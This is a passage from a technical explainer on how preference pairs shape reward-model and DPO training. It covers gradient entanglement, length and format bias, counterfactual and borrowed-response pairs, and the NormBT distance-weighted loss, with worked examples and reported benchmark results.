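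In the example, the gradients are the representations. The squared norms are 5 and 2, the inner product is 3, and $\eta e$ is 0.299. The chosen score changes by $0.299 \times (5 - 3)$, or 0.599, and the rejected score by $0.299 \times (3 - 2)$, or 0.299. These match the table exactly because the score is linear in the head's weights. Including the bias would add 1 to both squared norms and to the inner product, so both differences would stay the same.

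Subtracting the second formula from the first gives the change in the margin:

$$\Delta m \approx \eta e\left(\|g_c\|^2 - 2\,g_c \cdot g_r + \|g_r\|^2\right) = \eta e\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$$

A squared length can't be negative, so to first order a step on a pair never lowers that pair's own margin. The margin can still fall if the step is too large for the first-order approximation to hold, or because of steps on other pairs.

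There are three possible outcomes:

| Inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ | Chosen score | Rejected score |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Between them, with $g_c$ the shorter gradient | Falls | Falls more |
| Between them, with $g_r$ the shorter gradient | Rises more | Rises |

The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed both of their squared norms, so an update never lowers the chosen score while raising the rejected one. Switching the labels in the example gives the middle row. The 100-word response is now chosen, and the length weight drops to −0.601. Both scores fall, the chosen one from 0.1 to −0.101 and the rejected one from −0.3 to −0.701.

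In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for the change in any response's score when the reward model's backbone is fixed. The formula includes the two above as special cases. Training the backbone too adds terms that depend on its architecture. The behaviour they predicted from the simple formula still appeared when they trained all the weights, though they tested accuracy on reworded and translated responses, not the size of each score change.

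### Gradient entanglement

The account of joint rises and falls comes from research on training language models directly on preference pairs. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, called the effect "gradient entanglement". Their main case was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that does without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of a response is

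$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the one training started from, and $\beta$ is a constant. The first-order formulas are the same as before, with the gradients of the two log-probabilities in place of $g_c$ and $g_r$ and an extra factor of $\beta$.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the Reddit summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall, and those of the rejected summaries fell faster. The rejected summary often had the larger gradient, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. Methods that add a separate reward for making the chosen summary more likely raised its log-probability.

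They traced large inner products to tokens shared by the two responses. In a small experiment, they trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response. When the responses were just "Positive" or "Negative", the gradients soon pointed in opposing directions and the chosen response became more likely. When both responses ended in the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the gradients were more alike and the chosen response became less likely. The drop was larger when the shared ending was longer.

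The formulas don't fully explain this result. In the runs with common endings, the measured inner products were small enough that the chosen log-probability should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may have been too loose. The experiment supports the link between common wording and entanglement better than it supports the exact threshold.

The chosen response's probability can fall even when each response is a single token. Yuan and colleagues proved that DPO raises the chosen token's probability and lowers the rejected one's, but only for the case where training changes just the last layer and the model starts with equal probability on each plausible token. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained whole models on single prompts with one-word answers. At its lowest, the chosen answer's probability had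 fallen by between 0.21 and 0.96. They attribute part of the drop to similarity between the vectors the model uses to predict the two tokens. This similarity matters once training can also change the layers below the last one.

### When a joint fall does harm

A joint fall is a problem for a language model because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows the difference from a reward model with a simple case, in which the policy's log-probability relative to the reference is a weighted sum of features minus a normalising term. This term depends on the prompt and keeps the total probability at 1. It affects the probability of each response on its own but cancels in the margin, so the update follows the difference between the two responses' features, as in a score head.

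Suppose such a policy can write only four responses, of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, each with a probability of 25%. A judge prefers the 200-word response to the 100-word one, and training can change only a weight on length. With $\beta = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.5, one DPO step raises this weight from 0 to 0.25:

| Response | Reward-model score, before and after | Policy probability, before and after |
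|---|---|---|
| 100 words (rejected) | 0 → 0.25 | 25% → 16.5% |
| 200 words (chosen) | 0 → 0.50 | 25% → 21.2% |
| 300 words | 0 → 0.75 | 25% → 27.3% |
| 400 words | 0 → 1.00 | 25% → 35.0% |

The same step gives the reward model and the policy the same margin. It raises every score in the reward model, but in the policy it makes the response the judge preferred less likely and shifts probability to two responses the judge never saw.

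The responses that gain can be the opposite of what the developer wanted. When Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and that of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. To find the pairs responsible, they scored each one by

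$$s_c \cdot s_r - \|s_c\|^2$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over each response. This is the formula for the chosen response's change with its sign reversed and with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) restates the first-order formula in terms of the probability itself, which multiplies the change by the response's current probability. The same gradients therefore have little absolute effect on the probability of a response that the model almost never generates.

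Another remedy is to give the two pushes different strengths. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that many preference losses use the same two gradients and differ only in the strengths $d_c$ and $d_r$ that multiply them. In DPO these are equal. The chosen response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise as long as, for a positive inner product,

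$$\frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\|g_c\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{g_c \cdot g_r}$$

Chen and colleagues adjust the strengths during training to stay within this range, and they report better results on later tests in several settings.

This remedy would suit a reward model poorly, because features common to both responses cancel only when the two passes push equally hard. In the worked example with the 200- and 100-word responses, the squared norms are 6 and 3 and the inner product is 4 once the gradients include the bias, so the ratio would have to lie between 0.667 and 0.75. The rejected pass would then push harder than the chosen one, and the topic weight and the bias would both fall even though the pair gives no evidence about either.

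A reward model also needs it less. Its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one can rise without lowering another. The size of a joint rise can even depend on an arbitrary choice of how a feature is measured. If the length feature in the example counted hundreds of words above or below 150, the representations would be $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. The same step would raise the chosen score from 0.3 to 0.450 and lower the rejected score from 0.7 to 0.550. The margin, the loss and the model's ranking of any set of responses would be the same as with the original feature.

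Yuan and colleagues say that reward models also suffer from entanglement, with the key difference that the preference pairs don't update the language model directly. The policy later writes its own responses and learns from their scores. Yuan and colleagues leave the exact consequences for future work, but the four-response example suggests one. The reward model gives its highest score to the 400-word response, so a policy trained on that score would learn to write it. This would happen because of what the pair taught the reward model about length, whether or not the two original scores moved together.

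## Which features a preference pair teaches

In the last example, the 400-word response ended up with the highest score although no judge had compared it with anything. All scores come from the same weights, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of other responses.

### The effect on other responses

Suppose again that the backbone is fixed. One step on a pair adds $\eta e\,(h_c - h_r)$ to the head's weights, so the score of any other response, to the same prompt or a different one, changes by

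$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} = \eta\, e\; h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r)$$

In this formula from Razin and colleagues, $h_{\text{new}}$ is the other response's representation. Two texts with no words in common get the same change in reward if the backbone gives them the same representation.

In the worked example, the chosen response had 200 words, the rejected one had 100, and the weight on length started at −0.4. A third response on the same topic has 400 words, so $h_{\text{new}} = (1, 4)$. The difference between the chosen and rejected representations is $(0, 1)$, and its inner product with $(1, 4)$ is 4. With $\eta e = 0.299$, one step raises the third response's score by about 1.20, from −1.1 to 0.097. The second step raises it to 1.148, which moves it from last place among the three responses to first.

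The score would rise by the same amount whether the 400 words were excellent or nonsense, because the two numbers in the representation encode only topic and length.

If we add a second pair, in which the judge preferred a 100-word response to a 200-word one on the same topic, its difference is $(0, -1)$, so it pushes the length weight down. At the starting weight of −0.4, the model ranks the first pair incorrectly and the second correctly, with error terms of 0.599 and 0.401. The first pair has the larger gradient, so the weight moves up toward zero. At zero, the 100- and 200-word responses have equal scores, both error terms are 0.5, and the two gradients cancel. A weight that started above zero would fall to zero in the same way.

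### Length

Features that both responses share cancel, but a feature that differs in the same direction in most pairs gets a steady push, whether or not the judges cared about it. The opposing pairs also show where the push stops. Suppose a fraction $p$ of judges prefer the longer response, all pairs differ by 100 words, and nothing else distinguishes the responses. The gradients balance at the length weight $w_\ell$ for which

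$$p\,\big(1 - \sigma(w_\ell)\big) = (1-p)\,\sigma(w_\ell), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that the chosen response was longer in around 60% of the 700,000 preference pairs in a widely used collection. In the simplified model, $p = 0.6$ gives a weight of 0.405 per hundred words, which is a mild preference between responses of 100 and 200 words. But a response with 400 extra words would score 1.62 higher, and the model would give it an 84% chance of being chosen, although its training data included no judgments of pairs with such a gap.

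Real pairs differ in many other ways, so 0.405 isn't an estimate for any actual reward model, but the effect has the same direction in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to pick the best of eight responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday requests. The selected responses averaged 3,072 characters. After they changed the training pairs in a way described below, the average fell to 1,770.

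### Features that occur together

Length may be common in chosen responses because longer answers often contain more useful information. If length and useful information always occur together, training on the loss can't determine which one made the response preferred. Suppose the representation consists of correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. The chosen response is correct and has 200 words, and the rejected one is wrong and has 100. The difference is $(1, 1)$, so one step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises both weights equally, from 0 to 0.25. A wrong answer of 300 words then scores 0.75, higher than the 0.50 for a correct answer of 100 words.

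In a second pair, the correct and wrong answers have the same length, so the difference is $(1, 0)$ and the pair raises only the correctness weight. One step on both pairs together gives a correctness weight of 0.50 and a length weight of 0.25, so the short correct answer and the long wrong one both score 0.75.

The controlled pair makes a bigger difference with longer training. Razin and colleagues use a known result about logistic regression to show how a head on a fixed backbone behaves in the long run if it can order all the training pairs correctly. Its weights grow without bound, but their direction approaches that of the smallest weight vector that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. For the first pair alone, this vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which still ranks the long wrong answer first. For both pairs, it is $(1, 0)$, which gives length no weight. Reward models usually train for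 only one or two passes over the data, so they may stop well short of this limit.

### Format and planted phrases

Liu and colleagues tested the same mechanism with a feature that couldn't have influenced any judge. They added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a random 10% of chosen responses and trained a reward model on the altered data. Then they sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and counted how many of the winners contained it. The ordinary reward model selected responses with the phrase more often than one trained on their modified pairs. A second experiment put some chosen responses in bold and added an emoji to others, and the emoji had a similar effect.

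In the first experiment, planting the phrase in one in ten chosen responses was enough because no rejected response received it. Every pair containing the phrase therefore trained the network to score it higher.

### Neglect of the prompt

Both responses in an ordinary pair usually answer the prompt, so the effect of fitting the prompt largely cancels when their scores are compared. The model still learns about this feature from pairs in which the rejected response misses the point of the question, but such pairs are rare in a dataset where nearly every response is on topic.

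Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested whether reward models detect when a response drifts from the question. They had a language model write two longer versions of each chosen response in a test set, one that kept to the question and one that drifted slightly from it. On the helpfulness questions, a standard Bradley-Terry model with a 9-billion-parameter backbone picked the version that kept to the question 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. The drift was deliberately mild and the sample was small, so this doesn't mean the model would miss an answer to a completely different question.

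Some preference pairs force a model to use the prompt. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) includes safety data in which a refusal is the chosen response to a request for bomb-making instructions and the rejected response to a request for a cake recipe. These two kinds of pair push a weight on refusal alone in opposite directions, so the backbone has to combine the refusal with the user's request to order both correctly.

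Liu, Xiong and colleagues created this kind of pressure without collecting new judgements. For each prompt, they drew two other examples at random from the dataset and borrowed their chosen and rejected responses. This gives four responses that have nothing to do with the prompt, and 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own two responses wins against one of the four borrowed ones. Even the response the judge originally rejected wins.
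- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the label is a tie.

In the first group, half the winners and half the losers were originally chosen responses. Any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as length or bold type, is therefore about equally common on both sides, and its effects on training roughly cancel over the dataset. But the winner always fits the prompt better than the loser. The ties train the model to give two irrelevant responses similar scores, which counteracts any remaining preference for the longer or better-formatted one.

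Most of these pairs would be very easy, so Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran the ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, and the chosen and rejected responses were much more evenly balanced in length.

Their main reward model read both responses in one input, so the exact cancellation in a shared scoring function doesn't apply to it. But two other groups repeated the method with Bradley-Terry models that score each response separately. They were Lu and colleagues and Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. All three groups started from the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and tested on RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs. The figures are percentages of pairs in the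 right order, without and with the borrowed responses:

| Experiment | Average | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, both responses in one input | 80.6 → 84.2 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, separate scores | 79.1 → 83.5 | 58.9 → 69.2 | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4 |
| Lu and colleagues, separate scores | 83.1 → 84.4 | 63.4 → 68.0 | 89.7 → 81.0 | 82.9 → 91.4 |

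The average score and the score on hard chat questions rose in all three experiments. The safety and reasoning scores each rose in two and fell in one, so the method's effect on them seems to depend on the training data and setup. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used only 70,000 of the 700,000 pairs and replaced the tie label with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues had raised a plausible explanation for the drop in safety. If a judge rejected a response because it gave dangerous instructions, the new pairs can label it as preferred over an irrelevant but harmless response. A tie between two borrowed responses can also treat a safe response and an unsafe one as equally good. The researchers suggested filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model but hadn't tried it.

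The gains also carried over to choosing among newly generated responses. When Liu, Xiong and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses to AlpacaEval 2 prompts, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%.

Lu and colleagues propose a different remedy, which keeps the original pairs and changes how strongly each one counts. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response. Its error, $s$, is lower when the response fits the prompt better. They then add a multiple of the difference in $s$ to the margin inside the loss:

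$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

The head's gradient for a pair still has the direction $h_c - h_r$. If the chosen response fits the prompt better, the added term is negative and the error term grows, so the pair gets more weight. If the rejected response fits better, the pair gets less. Refusals often look off topic, so Lu and colleagues switch the term off for the 7% of pairs where it would most strongly favour the rejected response.

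This raised the unweighted RewardBench average from 83.1% to 85.4%, with a small drop in safety. In the test with rewritten responses, the model's rate of picking the version that kept to the question rose from 50.0% to 64.2%. In best-of-eight selection, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

### Counterfactual pairs

The pair with equal lengths and different correctness is a simple counterfactual pair, which shows how the same answer would look with one quality changed. Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce such pairs. Gemini first listed qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrote a weaker answer to improve one of them, or a stronger answer to damage one, while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewrite form a pair with a known label.

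They also took pairs of responses, including the rewritten ones, and placed them under an unrelated prompt with a tie label. For a tie with margin $m$, the loss and its derivative are

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two opposite labels, so a tie has the same effect as the two opposing length pairs. It pulls the margin toward zero, whether the margin is positive or negative.

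With separate scores and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 backbone, training on counterfactual pairs averaged 85.5% on RewardBench, compared with 83.5% for the method with borrowed responses and 79.1% for ordinary training. Most of the advantage came from safety, where counterfactual pairs scored 84.1%, borrowed responses 73.1% and ordinary training 69.3%. On hard chat questions, counterfactual pairs scored 65.8%, below the 69.2% for borrowed responses.

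Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the gains held for unfamiliar wording by using their own reconstruction of reWordBench, which alters RewardBench inputs without changing their meaning. The 23 alterations include paraphrasing and adding irrelevant text or code. In one version of the experiment, which used an open language model as the rewriter and a reward model that read both responses together, the reward model scored 60.0% after ordinary training, 64.7% after training with borrowed responses and 67.9% after training with counterfactual pairs. The gain held, but the model trained with counterfactual pairs had scored 85.2% on the unaltered inputs, so the alterations still lowered its score by about 17 points.

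### Training the backbone too

The formula for $\Delta r_{\text{new}}$ holds exactly only while the representations stay fixed. If training also changes the backbone, the first-order change in the new response's score has a second part:

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}} \approx \eta\, e \Big[ h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_c - h_r) + \big(J_{\text{new}}^\top w\big) \cdot \big((J_c - J_r)^\top w\big) \Big]$$

Here $J_{\text{new}}$ is the Jacobian of the new response's representation, defined like $J_c$ and $J_r$. The second part can change a score even when the first part is zero. Training on a pair can also change how the backbone represents a feature that both responses share. As the features change over many steps, a calculation that uses the original representations becomes less reliable. Most training programs also use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

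Even so, the simple formula's predictions held up when Razin and colleagues trained all the weights. In a controlled experiment, they used prompts that asked whether a language model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four handwritten answers that agreed, and the rejected ones were four that disagreed. Both the reward models and the DPO-style models learned these answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the reward models still ordered every pair correctly, while the DPO-style models were right on only about 2% of pairs.

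The results on real data were more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. Average accuracy was 75.2% on held-out pairs, 66.5% after rewording or translation, and 62.1% on mathematics and code. The DPO-style models did better on mathematics and code, at 72.0%. Reward models trained on mathematics reached 97.1% on held-out problems but only 50.5% on chat and code, about the same as guessing. A reward model with a good representation can apply a learned preference to new wording, but the same features may not matter in a new subject.

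### Problems with controlled pairs

Making each pair differ in only one quality doesn't remove preferences the model already has about other qualities. If both responses in every pair have the same length, for example, the length weight gets no gradient from the loss. The model keeps any preference for length it started with, which will affect its scores when it later compares responses of different lengths. Removing that preference requires ties or opposing pairs in which length varies. This fits an ablation by Srivastava and colleagues, in which training with the counterfactual pairs but no ties did worse than every version with ties.

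Rewriting a response to change one feature also changes others. A clearer answer may have to be longer, and a paraphrase can lose a fact. Srivastava and colleagues preferred to pair existing responses with unrelated prompts, partly because, they say, machine paraphrases don't reflect the more complex variations that occur when a reward model is in use. A rewriting model may also leave traces of its own style. If it were used only to damage good answers, those traces would appear only in rejected responses, and the reward model could learn them just as it learned the planted phrase. Using the same model to improve weak answers puts some of the traces in chosen responses too.

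Developers can limit these risks by mixing controlled pairs with ordinary ones. About a tenth of the 82,000 pairs in Skywork-Reward come from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected responses look polished but contain specific errors. The responses in these pairs average 222 tokens, compared with 527 for the whole collection, so even carefully designed pairs can differ from the rest in an obvious way.

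A reward model also should not ignore style entirely, because users sometimes ask for a particular one. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and uses a language model to write a prompt suited to each. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A model that always scores the same style highest can rank the right response first for only one of the four prompts, and a model that ignores style has no basis for choosing. Three Skywork reward models averaged between 64.7% and 70.0% on the benchmark.

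## How the similarity of two responses changes the size of the update

Counterfactual pairs differ in only one quality, so the two responses tend to have nearly identical representations. The head's gradient is proportional to the difference between those representations, so the model can learn very little from such a pair even when it is badly wrong about it.

### Equal errors, unequal updates

Suppose a model makes the same mistake on two pairs. In each, the rejected response scores about 0.4 higher than the chosen one, so the error term is 0.6. The first pair consists of two solutions to a programming problem that differ in one line, and their representations are 0.1 apart. In the second pair, one response refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, and their representations are 10 apart. The head's gradients have lengths of

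$$0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 \times 10 = 6$$

The changes in the margins are even more unequal. With a fixed backbone, one step on a pair changes its margin by $\eta\, e\, d^2$, where $d$ is the representation distance. At a learning rate of 0.01, the margin rises by 0.6 for the safety pair, which is enough to put the responses in the right order, and by 0.00006 for the programming pair.

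Training programs average the gradients of all pairs in a batch. A hundred programming pairs like this one, all with gradients in the same direction, would together have only as much influence on the head as one safety pair. Yet the programming pair may have the clearer label, since one wrong line can make a solution useless.

The AdamW optimiser divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight that only pairs of similar responses affect still gets steps of normal size. If similar and dissimilar pairs affect the same weight, the dissimilar pairs still account for most of its change.

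### Measurements on real pairs

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie et al., ICML 2026) calls this effect representation distance bias. Xie and colleagues sorted preference pairs into bins with nearly equal score differences, and therefore nearly equal error terms. Within each bin, the gradient grew steadily with representation distance.

The paper also compared the categories of RewardBench. Reasoning pairs, such as a correct program and one with a logical error, had the smallest average gradients and representation distances. The two responses in chat and safety pairs were much farther apart. The binned comparison is stronger evidence, because average gradients can also differ between categories when the model makes fewer mistakes in some of them.

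### Does the backbone follow the same rule?

For the head, the dependence on distance is exact, but nearly all of a reward model's weights are in the backbone. There, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit:

$$\|\nabla_\phi L\| \le e\,\|w\|\,K\,\|h_c - h_r\|$$

The argument assumes that $\|J_c - J_r\| \le K\|h_c - h_r\|$ for some constant $K$, which means that responses with similar representations also have similar Jacobians. The paper calls this a smoothness condition. But ordinary smoothness limits how fast the Jacobian changes as the input or the weights change. It doesn't limit how much the Jacobians of two different texts can differ when the texts have the same representation.

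A backbone with two weights gives a counterexample. Suppose it turns a text with features $a$ and $b$ into the number $\phi_1 a + \phi_2 b$, and both weights are 1. Texts with features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both get a representation of 1, so the distance between their representations is zero. The Jacobians of these representations with respect to the weights are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are 1.41 apart. With an error term of 0.6 and a head weight of 1, the backbone's gradient has a length of 0.85, although the supposed limit is zero.

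In real models, representation distance still correlates fairly strongly with the length of the margin's full gradient, which includes the backbone. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.928 for gemma-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.682 at the start of reward-model training and 0.932 somewhat later. But the correlation over all pairs can be high even when the closest pairs deviate greatly from the trend, and a correction for distance changes those pairs most.

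### NormBT

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that is larger for closer pairs:

$$L = -\frac{\mu}{\|h_c - h_r\| + \epsilon}\,\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $\mu$ is a running mean of the representation distance, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new $\mu$ is 0.9 times the old $\mu$ plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. Computing the scores already produces both representations, so the weight adds almost no computation.

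The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, because a larger distance between the two representations means a smaller weight, the network could lower the loss by moving them apart without improving the ranking.

If $\mu$ is 5, the programming pair gets a weight of 50 and the safety pair a weight of 0.5. Both head gradients then have a length of 3. The programming pair's margin changes by 0.003 and the safety pair's by 0.3, so the ratio between the changes falls from 10,000 to 100.

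### Results on RewardBench

The experiments used the two small models above as backbones and two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. One was a random sample from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons from several open datasets. The other was the Skywork collection, in a version from which its developers had removed most of the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. Each model trained on its data once, with all weights adjustable. The figures are percentages of pairs in the right order, with the ordinary loss and with NormBT:

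| Backbone and data | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 → 73.57 | 95.25 → 95.81 | 40.35 → 39.80 | 77.97 → 77.97 | 75.41 → 80.71 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 → 76.96 | 95.53 → 96.93 | 49.89 → 49.78 | 81.69 → 84.19 | 71.70 → 76.93 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 78.63 → 80.12 | 81.28 → 83.80 | 73.36 → 73.46 | 82.43 → 82.50 | 77.46 → 80.71 |
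| Llama, Skywork | 80.31 → 81.48 | 86.03 → 83.80 | 78.29 → 78.73 | 89.86 → 88.78 | 67.05 → 74.60 |

The average rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four settings. The printed average for Llama with the ordinary loss on Unified-Feedback looks wrong. It is given as 75.24, but the four category scores have a mean of 74.70, which would make that gain 2.3 points.

Reasoning, the category with the closest pairs, accounts for about 85% of the total improvement, as the theory predicts. Scores on hard chat questions fell slightly in both Unified-Feedback settings. Llama lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety when trained on the Skywork pairs.

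Xie and colleagues also looked at the RewardBench pairs on which the two Gemma models trained on Unified-Feedback disagreed. Among these, NormBT had its clearest advantage on pairs whose two responses were a small distance apart in the original gemma-2b-it. This is more direct evidence than the category scores that the gain is related to distance.

The improvement also persisted across repeated runs. With 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs and five random seeds for each loss, the mean RewardBench score rose from 68.15 to 69.62 and the mean reasoning score from 65.34 to 70.50. The safety score fell by 0.16 points.

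In a test of best-of-n sampling, the Gemma models trained on Unified-Feedback selected from up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, then scored the selected responses, and those selected with NormBT scored higher. The larger model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so it may share some errors with the models whose selections it scored.

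### Step size as another explanation

One of the paper's ablations makes the results harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues removed the running mean and used $1/\|h_c - h_r\|$ as the weight. This divides all the weights in a batch by the same number, so close pairs gain as much influence relative to distant ones as before. Yet the Gemma model's average on Unified-Feedback fell from 73.57 to 67.78, below the 72.25 of the ordinary loss, and its reasoning score fell from 80.71 to 65.04.

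Xie and colleagues trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, where steps are proportional to the gradient. If both runs used the same learning rate, removing the running mean had the same effect as dividing that rate by $\mu$. The mean distance also shifted a good deal during training, so removing it changed how step sizes varied over the run. They attribute the drop to this drift. Either way, step size made a difference of almost six points, more than four times NormBT's gain over the ordinary loss.

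The appendix describes a wide search over learning rates for the ordinary loss and a narrower one for the margin and label-smoothing variants. It doesn't give any of the values or state how Xie and colleagues chose the rate for NormBT or for the run without the running mean.

Step size probably doesn't fully explain NormBT's advantage. The ordinary loss had a tuned learning rate, so larger or smaller steps shouldn't have improved it much. The running mean also keeps the average length of the head's gradients about the same as before, as long as error and distance are unrelated.

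NormBT doesn't keep the average weight near 1, although Xie and colleagues suggest that it does. For two pairs with distances of 0.1 and 10, the mean distance is 5.05, the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, and their average is 25.5. If the backbone's gradients for close pairs are larger than the distance implies, as in the two-weight example, NormBT takes larger steps in the backbone. Tuning both losses over the same range of learning rates would help distinguish between the two explanations.

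Two other ablations changed the distance measure. Using cosine similarity between the final vectors gave an average of 71.88, and using the distance between vectors averaged over all tokens gave 69.68. Xie and colleagues take this as support for using the final token, whose vector goes directly into the head. The new measures may also have changed the step size.

### Whether the weight changes the optimum

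A weight based on distance is the same whichever response the judge prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers response $a$ to response $b$, let $m$ be the score of $a$ minus the score of $b$, and let $v$ be the pair's weight. The expected loss and its derivative are

$$-v\big[p\log\sigma(m) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad v\,\big(\sigma(m) - p\big)$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(m) = p$, for any positive $v$. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and the network can represent their scores, one set of scores is optimal for every pair, with or without the weights. With unlimited data, NormBT would then change only how quickly training approaches those scores.

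The weights do matter when no set of scores fits all the pairs. Suppose a model can use only length, and 60% of judges prefer the longer response whether the difference is 100 words or 1,000. The ordinary loss gives a length weight of 0.044 per hundred words, while NormBT gives 0.076:

| Difference in length | Judges who prefer the longer | Ordinary loss | NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 60% | 51.1% | 51.9% |
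| 1,000 words | 60% | 60.9% | 68.1% |

NormBT matches the judges slightly better on the close pairs and much worse on the distant ones. This case is extreme, but it shows how better results on reasoning could come with worse results elsewhere.

There is also a statistical argument for giving distant pairs more influence. With a fixed backbone, the information that a label provides about the head's weights is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))\,d^2$. At equal margins, a label on the safety pair provides 10,000 times as much of this information as one on the programming pair. Xie and colleagues note that some methods for choosing which pairs to label favour distant ones for similar reasons, but they argue that a standard reward model also trains its backbone, so a small distance may only mean that the backbone hasn't yet learned to tell the responses apart.

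### Noise in close pairs

A small distance can also mean that there is nothing to learn. If two responses are near-duplicates of equal quality, the judge's choice between them is random. At a distance of 0.1 and an error term of 0.5, the head's gradient has a length of 0.05 under the ordinary loss. With NormBT and a running mean of 5, its length is 2.5, and its sign depends on that random choice. Over many such pairs the gradients would tend to cancel, but in a short training run they make each step noisier.

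*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares several losses for graded preferences, reports that labelling errors are more common when annotators express only a slight preference. A small distance between responses doesn't always mean a slight preference, because a single wrong character can break a program. But when a pair has both, NormBT amplifies the update from a less reliable label.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data and near-duplicates may need extra handling. They removed pairs whose responses had identical ratings, so their experiments don't show how NormBT performs on a less carefully filtered dataset.

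### Losses that change the error term

Most other variants of the loss leave the distance alone and change the number that multiplies $h_c - h_r$ in the head's gradient. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out three that use the strength of a preference:

- Llama 2's loss sets a required gap between the scores. In one version, the gap is 3 for "significantly better" and falls to 0 for "negligibly better".
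- The scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the whole loss by 1, 2 or 3.
- Soft labels replace certainty about the judge's choice with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

Label smoothing resembles the last of these but uses one probability for all pairs, often 0.9. For a pair with the strongest preference, the multipliers are as follows:

| Loss | Multiplier | At margin −2 | At margin 2 |
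|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $1 - \sigma(m)$ | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Required gap of 3 | $1 - \sigma(m - 3)$ | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| Scaled by 3 | $3(1 - \sigma(m))$ | 2.642 | 0.358 |
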